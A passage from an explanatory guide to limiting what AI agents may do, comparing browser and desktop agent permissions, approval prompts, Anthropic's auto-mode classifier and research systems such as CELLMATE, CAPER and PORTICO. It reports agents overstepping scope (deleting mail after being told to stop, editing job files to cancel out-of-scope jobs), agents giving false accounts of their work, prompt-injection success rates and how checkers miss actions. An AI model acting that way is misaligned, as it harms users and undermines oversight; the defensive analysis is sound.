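| Codex Chrome extension | The user's own | The user |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", the newer side panel, which runs as a Cowork session, asks before each action, and the user can allow everything on that website, allow the action once, or refuse. The older panel proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use, and needs further permission to use others. For the boiler errand, the older design seems better because the user can read the list of sites before Claude acts. But the newer panel defaults to "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews its own actions and stops only when something looks unsafe.

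Anthropic describes the third mode as one in which Claude doesn't pause to ask for approval, but the same guide lists actions that need the user's permission in every mode, such as entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Choosing this mode and relying on those exceptions would be unwise.

If a user permanently allows Claude to use a website, it can act there without asking, except when it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic cautions that some of the actions it takes may be unintended. Other actions are prohibited whatever the user allows, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting emails, and following instructions found in emails or web pages. These prohibitions are well chosen, because if they work, an assistant using webmail couldn't repeat what happened to Yue. Anthropic doesn't specify which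 prohibitions software enforces and which depend on the model recognising the situation. Some presumably depend on the model, because deleting an email is a click like any other.

Administrators of company accounts can use allowlists and blocklists. Home users can review the sites they have approved and revoke that approval, and Anthropic blocks some kinds of high-risk website.

Google leaves the choice of sites mostly to Gemini, and the user reviews its plan and starts the task. Parker describes the boundary Google uses, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If an advert on a page comes from a site on neither list, the model never receives it. An agent gathering a recipe from one site and filling a basket at another would need to read the first and act on the second. It would have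 no access to a third site, even if the user were logged in there.

A model that doesn't see the web page's content decides which sites are relevant, so hidden text can't influence it directly. As a second check, a model Google calls the User Alignment Critic vetoes proposed actions that don't serve the user's goal. The browser can enforce the lists firmly, but a model draws them up and may include a site that the user wouldn't have. Parker acknowledged in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. On its current help page, Google promises only that Gemini keeps to websites and actions relevant to the task.

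Chrome asks the user before Gemini visits banking and medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot access. Gemini may ask the user to take over when a task involves making a final payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Google still tells users that they are responsible for mistakes, including unexpected purchases. For someone who wants the agent to use the web only on request, the most useful control may be the simple setting that turns off "Let Gemini browse for you".

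OpenAI's arrangements have changed the most. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent used no existing cookies, and it paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that worked in a virtual browser, had a similar "watch mode". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the product is no longer available, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working.

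The choice of browser has partly replaced the logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer, for paying users, that has no access to the user's own tabs, cookies or saved passwords. The desktop app's built-in browser is also separate from the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Users can still sign in to sites in both browsers. In the cloud browser, a login session from one task remains available to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent may still have access to an account weeks after the user signed in for a different task.

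OpenAI has moved further from the supervised mode. Its cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer, and the user doesn't need to watch until it asks in the chat to confirm a payment, a booking or another action that is hard to reverse. This is more convenient and probably fine for a restaurant booking, but on a bank's website the agent can read a great deal before it reaches anything that needs confirmation.

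By default, the cloud browser asks before it visits a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Approving a site doesn't approve consequential actions on it, and the boiler example suggests the two should be separate. ChatGPT decides when a task needs the browser, so a user who wants it to open pages only on request should leave the setting on "Always ask".

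For tasks that do need the user's own logins, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that asks about each new website by its host name. The user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. Access to browsing history needs a fresh approval every time. But Chrome gives the extension permission to read and change all the user's data on all websites, so only Codex's own rules limit it to the sites the user approved.

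### How often hostile pages succeed

All of this matters more because models sometimes obey a hostile page. A single attack against Claude Opus 4.7 has a 0.1% chance of success, and Anthropic measured a 5% to 6% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance, independently of the others, that figure would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate is somewhat lower, which suggests that some of the test's targets resisted almost every attack while others were more vulnerable. An attacker on the web can easily make 100 attempts, because a single shopping page can hold hundreds of reviews by strangers.

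Reported attack success rates are lower for browser agents. Travis Media's blog post *Claude for Chrome* cites Anthropic as reporting a rate below 0.08% for a set of known techniques and roughly 1% for an adaptive attacker with 100 tries in each environment. The Opus 4.7 figures came from different tests, so the gap between 1% and 5% doesn't show that browsing is safer than other work.

Results also depend heavily on how good the attacks are. WASP, a public test of browser agents, uses fixed attacks. When Meng and colleagues repeated it, fewer than 17% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models they tried, all of them now old. They took this as a sign that the test was too weak for them to learn much about a defence from it, and for their own experiment they assumed the attacker had already won.

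### Checking requests instead of clicks

CELLMATE, the system that Meng and colleagues built, checks the messages the browser sends to websites instead of trying to interpret clicks. When a click does something on a website, the browser normally sends the site an *HTTP request*, which contains an address and a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting something. On GitLab, for example, one particular POST request adds a login key to the user's account, no matter how the agent came to send it. CELLMATE runs as a Chrome extension, so it can see the details of each request, which encryption normally hides from a network proxy.

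To translate requests into actions that people understand, Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an *agent sitemap*, a list that matches its requests to names such as "view cart" or "place order". The website's developers or another trusted party also write ready-made policies, such as one that allows an order if the total is below a chosen amount.

Suppose the user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. A model first identifies the websites the user named, here only Amazon. It then chooses the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in the $50 limit. The model receives only the user's words and the policy descriptions, so a hostile page can't affect its choice. After the user confirms the result, the extension checks every request until the task ends. It refuses requests to unrelated sites, including redirects.

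This gives "only when I ask" a strict meaning. If the user asks for a coffee maker without naming a shop, CELLMATE grants no access. That will annoy people, but it also means the landlord's email can't give the agent access to the page, because only the user's own message can add a site.

An agent could get around a $50 spending limit by checking out two carts at $49 each, so CELLMATE can also count orders and stop after one. The total may appear on the page but not in the request, so the extension has to read it from the page and keep it up to date. If the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out, the total could be wrong, so the prototype slows down rapid actions.

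To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attackers' goals from WASP's GitLab tasks, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. The active policies allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. Each attack needed an action the policies didn't allow, so the result shows that the mechanism works but shows little about attacks that stay within the rules. An agent allowed to comment on issues, for example, can still post a harmful comment.

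The models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in retail, in travel and in software projects. They did worse when they also had to fill in details such as a price limit. On the 32 retail tasks with such details, Claude Opus 4.5 got 31 fully right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 26. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A user reading the confirmation would have a fair chance of noticing that mistake, but might overlook a missing quantity.

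The checks made a series of page loads take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the length of the sitemap. With 100 entries, the total time rose from 13.93 to 14.94 seconds. Few users would notice the delay, because an agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model.

The main obstacle is adoption. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations, and they rely on website developers to write sitemaps for other sites and keep them current. AC4A's lists of protected page parts create a similar burden. If a sitemap is incomplete, the missing actions get no more protection than they have today. CELLMATE also doesn't check WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. Still, it applies limits at a point where software can distinguish reading from deleting, and none of the commercial products seems to offer home users anything as precise.

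### Control of the whole desktop

Some agents can operate any program on the screen, which on a Mac takes two permissions. Screen Recording lets the agent's app see other apps' windows, and Accessibility, which exists mainly for software that helps disabled people, lets it click and type in them. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* says that users must specifically grant Accessibility access in the system's settings. The older macOS 11 version of the page warned that granting it also exposes contacts, calendar and other information. ChatGPT's optional Computer History feature uses the two permissions to record clicks, typing and switches between apps, according to 9to5Mac.

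The permission belongs to a program, which may cover more software than the user thinks. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* explains that macOS identifies a program by its digital signature, its identifier and its location on the disk. Many agents and add-ons run through Node, a shared program that executes JavaScript. If the user grants Accessibility to Node, any other package that runs through the same copy may also get control of the screen. OpenClaw's developers advise granting Accessibility to their signed app instead, and removing any entry for Node allowed by mistake.

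macOS has a narrower permission called Automation, which governs whether one app can control others. Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* shows where to switch it on or off for each app. But it too grants control of an app, with no way to say which of the app's functions the agent may use.

OpenAI and Anthropic add their own limits. Codex asks before using each app, and it can't operate terminal programs or itself, since either could bypass its other rules. It also can't approve macOS's security prompts or sign in as an administrator. Anthropic says its version has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Claude also asks before using each app, and it blocks some trading and cryptocurrency apps by default.

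When Claude Code controls the screen, what Claude can do depends on the kind of app. It can look at browsers but not click in them, and it can click in terminals but not type. It has full control of most other apps. The approval prompt includes a warning that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file. Making browsers view-only is a good decision, because it stops screen control from becoming a second way to act on websites. Codex doesn't have this restriction, and if the user approves a browser as an app, it can work on pages where the user is already signed in. Someone who wants Codex to use web pages only on request should leave browsers off its list of approved apps.

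None of these permissions can be limited to a single task. The operating system can identify the program making a request and the app it would control, but an instruction to click looks the same whether the button archives a message or deletes it. An email assistant with permission to control the Mail app can therefore search, send and delete messages, and change the filters. Folder permissions have the same weakness, since a folder may hold one document the task needs and fifty it doesn't. Desktop apps also have no common equivalent of the web request, so a system like CELLMATE has no standard point at which to check what a click is about to do.

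Alpert complains that users have no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank and a few files containing keys. Desktop systems separate user accounts from one another, but most people do everything in a single account. Codex already runs its commands under separate accounts on Windows. A user could do the same for screen control by creating an account for the agent, on Windows or a Mac, and signing in there only to the apps it needs. This keeps the agent away from the main account's open windows and saved logins, but the agent can still reach everything in each app it can use.

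For most jobs it's better not to give the agent screen control at all. OpenAI recommends using a plugin or an MCP server instead whenever the target app has one, and Anthropic warns that screen control in Cowork lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. A mail tool that can search and draft gives the email assistant what it needs, and the harness can at least distinguish those two operations.

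## Using approval prompts and automatic approval

No list of rules can settle every action in advance, because deleting a file may be what the user wants in one task and a serious mistake in another. Most harnesses therefore leave some decisions until the agent proposes an action, when either the user or a model decides whether it runs.

### Four levels of autonomy

Products use different names for their settings, but most offer some version of these four:

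| Setting | What happens when the agent proposes an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The user decides | The user stops reading the prompts |
| Ask for unfamiliar actions | Saved rules let familiar actions run, and the user decides the rest | The rules may allow more than the user realises |
| Let a classifier decide | A model approves or blocks the action | The model makes mistakes that the user may never see |
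| Never ask | The action runs unless a fixed rule or a sandbox stops it | Nobody compares the action with the request |

On the first setting, an email assistant would ask before every search. On the second, it could search and draft freely but would ask before emailing a new address. On the third, a model would compare each outgoing message with the user's request. On the fourth, the assistant would send messages without any check.

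Claude Code now uses a classifier by default, in what Anthropic calls *auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and team plans from 14 August, and an October update to it said most Claude apps would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. A project's own settings can't turn on auto mode or the mode that never prompts for approval, which is sensible because a stranger may have written those settings.

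### How people answer prompts

OpenHands's low overeager rates in Qu and colleagues' benchmark suggest that stopping to ask the user can help. But it helps only if the user considers the question. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, a problem called *approval fatigue*. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. Adding the operating-system sandbox had cut the number of prompts by 84%, because most commands inside it run without a prompt.

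A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If 20 of every 1,000 requests went beyond what the user wanted, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98% of all requests, which is more than real users did. The rate doesn't measure whether users refused the right requests. The 84% figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

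*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is reasonable if the damage is easy to undo, but an interruption often comes after the harmful action, and Yue's agent kept deleting mail after she told it to stop. The pattern may also be partly due to people who found the product unsafe no longer using it.

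An experiment gives better evidence about people's attention to permission prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

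The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at home. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline during a session is what you would expect from approval fatigue.

Users seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. They may reject a plan just because they want a different design, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them.

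### A command doesn't show its effect

Approval prompts have the same weakness as command filters, which is that a command's text doesn't determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command is safe in one folder and destructive in another. The user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. Each project's build file defines what the "clean" step does. In one project, it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. Neither a person nor a model can tell the two cases apart from the command alone.

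The CAPER system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. It first saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command in the original with the network off and withholds the output from the agent. It records which files changed, whether the command read any protected files, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

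On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with CAPER and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with the other systems. CAPER blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe, so more frequent refusals alone don't explain its lower harm rates.

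This method works only for effects that the harness can reverse. CAPER can't try out sending an email, since restoring a container doesn't recall a message. But if the approval prompt shows the recipients, the full text and the attachments, the user can see nearly everything that will happen, which isn't possible when the prompt shows a shell command.

### Permissions that outlast their task

Choosing "Don't ask again" turns approval of one action into a rule for later ones. Suppose a user is filing documents from their landlord and lets the assistant save attachments without asking. That is a sensible choice for this job, but a month later the same rule lets the assistant save an attachment from a stranger.

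Such rules are common and often very broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can run almost any code. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for the shell.

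*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies the same problem within a single task. An agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it for hours. The paper's system, PORTICO, withdraws each temporary permission when the subtask that required it ends.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change into a second file. A contract written beforehand gives the agent access to the first file and its tests, lets it request the second file when needed, and never allows access to the packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues *handles*, temporary tokens that each permit one kind of operation on that file. The agent makes its edit and the tests pass, which the contract defines as the end of the subtask. PORTICO then removes the handles from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse them.

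Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the subtasks ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission, while the other system allowed all ten. This shows that the mechanism works, but the test didn't measure how often agents reuse old permissions in ordinary work. In a survey of 39 papers that includes PORTICO, Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers addressed overeager actions in response to harmless requests.

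PORTICO also depends on someone writing the contract and on a reliable signal that a subtask has finished. Passing tests give programmers that signal. Saving an attachment also has a clear end, but an open-ended task like "keep my inbox tidy" doesn't. Withdrawing access to a file doesn't remove what the agent has already read, such as a password, from its context. IntentCap's leases, which each cover a single operation, expire sooner but require more decisions.

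Without such a system, users can get part of the benefit by choosing "allow once" and deleting saved rules when a job ends.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three groups, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reading and searching run without a check, as do actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later in the project's saved history. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let almost any code run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

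The classifier's fast first stage either allows an action or flags it, and leans towards flagging. A second stage reasons about flagged actions and makes the final decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and leaves out tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results for attacks before the agent reads them.

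When the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary, benign actions by employees' agents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The user might, for example, have approved a similar action earlier or asked for something related. An email assistant would make the same mistake if it treated "tidy my inbox" as consent to delete mail permanently.

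### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are overeager and 980 are benign:

| | Number | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions that run | 20 | 17% | 3.4 |
| Benign actions that auto mode blocks | 980 | 0.4% | 3.9 |

Auto mode would correctly block about 17 overeager actions and let about 3 run. It would also wrongly block about 4 benign actions, so about four in five of its blocks would be right. If only 2 of the 1,000 actions were overeager, about 70% of the blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier was just as accurate. Users might then conclude that it was useless and turn it off.

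The first stage alone would let only about 1 of the 20 overeager actions run, but it would block about 83 benign ones. Adding the second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but lets about two more overeager actions run.

The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on so few cases. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, or between 2 and 6 of the 20 overeager actions. These numbers also don't measure damage. One of the 3 actions that run could create an unwanted draft or delete the user's home folder.

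### AmPermBench and later tests

An independent test found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and clean up files or branches (separate lines of work in a project). They gave the requests to Claude Code in auto mode and checked every action that changed something.

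| | Anthropic's tests | AmPermBench, all actions | AmPermBench, actions the classifier checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions missed | 17% of 52 | 81.0% of 142 | 70.3% of 91 |
| Authorised actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 19.8% of 111 | 31.9% of 69 |

The tests differ mainly in how hard their cases are. Anthropic used actions from its employees' real work, most of them presumably routine. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote many requests that didn't fully specify their targets, and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, one request might be to cancel "my" old jobs when a colleague's job had almost the same name. Ji and colleagues say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, and that the difference is due more to the workload than to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

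AmPermBench also revealed a gap in what auto mode checks. When agents couldn't find the usual command for a task, they often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode didn't send these edits to the classifier because the file was inside the project. Such edits accounted for 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were out of scope. Anthropic's reason for skipping edits is sound for source code, which a user can review and restore, but it makes less sense when changing a file has an immediate effect elsewhere.

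In November, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so they showed little sign of being able to tell the two apart on these tasks.

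Most of these actions broke rules that nobody had stated, so a human reviewer couldn't have known them either. Stating the rules greatly reduced the misses, but changing the model did little to improve the checkers' judgement. In Codex, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the standard model missed 77. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and the harness treats a missing answer as a block.

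Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it rated the possible damage as small. Checkers also need information about what an action will affect. In a common test procedure with clear rules, they missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't read earlier tool results, and 4% when they could. The job's owner often appears only in those results. Anthropic hides them from its checker to protect against planted instructions, which makes this kind of mistake harder to catch.

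Anthropic's later tests were more favourable, but the harm they covered was more obvious. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", which seems too strong given the 7% miss rate in Apollo's test.

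Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Auto mode is very probably an improvement for people who approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic says it may be a step backwards for those who read every command carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

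### Asking people who can't read commands

Anthropic gives the example of a command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. Most office workers can't judge whether to approve such a command. If they refuse everything they don't understand, the agent can hardly use the shell. If they approve it anyway, the prompt adds no protection, and they may be blamed for any damage. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork its always-on boundary.

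That seems right for shell commands. Nick Davidov understood that he was giving permission to delete temporary Office files, but the resulting script deleted his family's photos. Being able to read commands isn't enough either, since the professional testers approved most of the dangerous ones.

It would be a mistake to remove every prompt, though. People who can't read a shell command can still recognise a wrong recipient or a message they don't want to archive. It makes sense to ask them only about effects they can judge:

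| What the assistant wants to do | What to do instead of showing a command |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Show the recipients, full text and attachments |
| Archive 40 messages | Show a list of senders and subjects with tick boxes |
| Convert an attachment | Use a tool that can only convert files in the attachments folder |
| Rerun a failed command outside the sandbox | Refuse by default and explain what won't work |

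A classifier can help with the actions in between without the fatigue that users get from reviewing prompts. But it can't infer a limit that the user never stated. The published tests of auto mode also mostly cover coding, so they don't show how well it would judge other actions, such as a reply to a landlord.

Even clear prompts lose their value when there are too many. Someone who approves thirty replies a day will probably send one without reading it. The assistant can save routine replies as drafts for the user to review in one batch, and interrupt only for messages that are urgent, go to a new address or include an attachment.

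## Testing the limits and undoing damage

Several of the limits described so far appeared in the settings but did nothing. To find out whether a limit works, the user has to try an action it should block. An email assistant is fairly easy to test because most of what it does leaves a trace in the mailbox.

### A test for the email assistant

The user starts with two lists: what the assistant must be able to do and what it must not. The first list matters because an assistant that can't do anything would pass every test of its restrictions, but the user would probably soon loosen them. Anthropic recommends trying tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first, so a new mailbox with a few invented messages is a good place to start.

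| Request | Expected result | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find the landlord's latest message | Works | The answer matches the message |
| Draft a reply | Works | Drafts folder |
| Send the draft without asking | Fails | Sent folder and log |
| Delete a test message | Fails | Inbox, trash folder and log |
| Save a short note on the desktop | Fails | Desktop and log |
| Open a well-known public web page | Fails | Log |

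The forbidden requests are all harmless, so nothing is lost if a limit turns out not to work.

Before making any requests, the user should check which settings are in effect. OpenClaw's inspection command lists them for the current session. It also shows whether the sandbox's tool rules come from the individual agent, the whole installation or the defaults, which helps explain unexpected results. In Claude Code, the `/sandbox` command shows which sandbox mode is active.

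The next step is to run OpenClaw's audit and work through its warnings. OpenClaw recommends dealing first with any agent that has tools turned on and can be messaged by strangers, then with exposure to the public internet. Remote browser control, file permissions, plugins and the choice of model come later. The automatic repair is deliberately narrow. It can tighten file permissions, restrict open group chats and make logs hide sensitive details again, but it leaves most other decisions to the user. A less obvious warning is about keeping the agent's data in a folder that iCloud or Dropbox syncs, because conversations and access tokens are then copied to that service too.

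The audit can warn about an unrestricted shell that someone turned on deliberately, but it can't determine what the user intended, such as that an assistant should handle only email. So the user also has to test the limits by asking the assistant to do forbidden things.

When the assistant refuses a test request, the user needs to know whether software blocked it or the model declined. A model that declines because of an instruction may comply next week. Making the request plainly, with nothing in the prompt against it, gives the model less reason to refuse. OpenClaw's logs record when a tool rule removes a tool or the sandbox's rules block a call, and they name the rule and the tool. If the limit comes from the mail account's permissions, the mail tool should return an error from the provider. Without such evidence, it is safest to assume that the limit is only an instruction.

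The user should also check the mailbox itself instead of relying on the assistant's account of what it did, since agents sometimes give false accounts. Zhong and colleagues likewise checked the results directly in their tests. They gave each agent a fresh folder, then used a program to compare the files with the expected result.

OpenClaw advises running the audit regularly, especially after changing the configuration or opening the agent to a network. The rest of the test is worth repeating then too, and after every update, because an update can change a default or replace a plugin's code. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change how it behaves after the user has approved it. An assistant that uses a remote mail server add-on therefore needs an occasional test even if nothing seems to have changed on the user's computer.

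### Questions for the vendor

Some weaknesses won't show up in a test like this. For example, the assistant may save an attachment in the right folder, but another program may later run code in that file. Cohen and colleagues found this kind of weakness in several coding agents, and they list seven questions for buyers to ask a vendor. The right-hand column below applies those questions to the email assistant.

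| Question | What it means for an email assistant |
|---|---|
| What can the agent write? | Ideally, only drafts and files in the attachments folder |
| Which programs on the computer trust what it writes? | Anything that automatically opens or processes saved attachments |
| Which background services can it reach? | It shouldn't need any beyond its mail tool |
| Which commands skip approval, and why? | None, if it has no shell |
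| Do the rules check names, paths or actual effects? | Whether a rule against sending covers every tool that can send |
| Can the product distinguish the user's files from the agent's? | Whether the user can tell which drafts the assistant wrote |
| What does the product record when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote? | Whether anyone could trace the harm back to an attachment |

Cohen and colleagues also ask which controls are fixed rules and which depend on the model's behaviour. This may be the most useful question for a home user. For example, it is unclear from Claude in Chrome's list of prohibited actions whether fixed rules block those actions or the model is relied on to avoid them.

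Few home users will get a vendor's engineers to explain how a limit works, but they can check the documentation. If the documentation doesn't explain it either, they have good reason not to rely on that limit for anything important.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the user makes 100 varied attempts to get the assistant to send a message without approval, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

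p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

An assistant that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 tests in a row about one time in 20. After 100 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3%, with 95% confidence. An assistant with that failure rate would very likely send at least one unapproved message in its next 100 opportunities. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

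This calculation is most useful for limits that depend on a model, which can respond differently each time. A fixed rule normally produces the same result for the same call, so repeating one request 100 times adds little. A better test is to try each forbidden action once through every tool that might allow it, in every kind of session the assistant uses. A rule may work in the user's own chat but not in a conversation that starts when mail arrives.

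The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions in which the assistant will work. Yue's tests in a small inbox didn't, so running more of them might never have revealed the problem. A user can reduce this risk by including in the tests a long session and a mailbox with thousands of invented messages.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation because they look for cases the tests missed and learn from each failure, rather than choosing their attempts at random. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, resisted single injection attempts much better than a series of 100 adaptive ones. A clean result from ordinary requests is therefore reasonable evidence about accidents, but little evidence about attacks.

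A clean audit proves even less, since it shows only that the audit found none of the problems it checks for. OpenClaw's developers say no setup is perfectly secure. They advise starting with the least access that works and adding more as the user gains confidence.

### NCC Group's review of coding agents

Professional testers can look for attacks that most users couldn't try. In May 2026, Plaskett reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group (*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*). He had trouble telling which attacks the vendors would consider vulnerabilities and which they would consider intended behavior. Coding agents are supposed to run commands, so running a harmful one doesn't necessarily mean that a security control has failed.

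Plaskett found that protection varied widely between products, between operating systems, and between the desktop and command-line versions of one product. Claude Code's command-line version had its sandbox off by default and relied on permission rules, while Cursor's desktop editor on the Mac had its sandbox on. Cursor's command-line agent is a separate program with its own sandbox options. Test results from one app therefore may not apply to another app with the same name.

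All the agents he reviewed could also run some actions outside the sandbox, usually with the user's permission. He considers these escalation paths a promising subject for further research. Many of the vulnerabilities reported in Claude Code so far let an attacker use supposedly read-only tools to change files or run code. Flaws found in one agent often turned up in others because their developers had made similar design choices, so when a vendor announces a fix, users of competing products have reason to check for the same problem.

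Plaskett's review mainly covers ways to run unauthorised code. It leaves out MCP servers and plugins because others have already documented their risks. An email assistant usually gets its mail access through one of these add-ons and may not run code at all, so the review is less useful for judging such an assistant.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers win money for demonstrating previously unknown flaws in popular products. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its Zero Day Initiative, which reports the flaws to vendors so that they can fix them. The Berlin contest in May 2026 had a category for coding agents for the first time.

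Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), a successful attack required the agent to encounter something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a software project, while doing a common coding task. The contestant then had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent itself. Attacks that needed the user to have turned off permission checks didn't count, nor did getting a model to produce forbidden text, unless doing so crossed a security boundary.

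The contest lasted three days. On the first, as Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, one team beat Codex, another ran out of time, and two more demonstrated bugs in Codex and Claude Code that the vendors already knew about. The organisers call such a result a *collision*. The attack works on stage, but the contestant isn't the first to find the bug. Together with Childs's results for the second day and the third, the outcomes were:

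| Product | Full wins | Collisions | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 attempts worked, and they earned $205,000 of the contest's $1,298,250 in prizes. All three attacks on Claude Code worked, although none scored a full win. For a user, a collision may be worse than a new discovery, since it can mean that the vendor knew about a flaw and hadn't yet fixed it in the version tested.

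The contest shows that skilled people could break all the tested products during normal use, with the safety features on, so a home test that finds no problems may have missed some. The results don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against an ordinary user, because contestants choose their targets and can prepare for weeks, and the organisers received more applications than they could accept.

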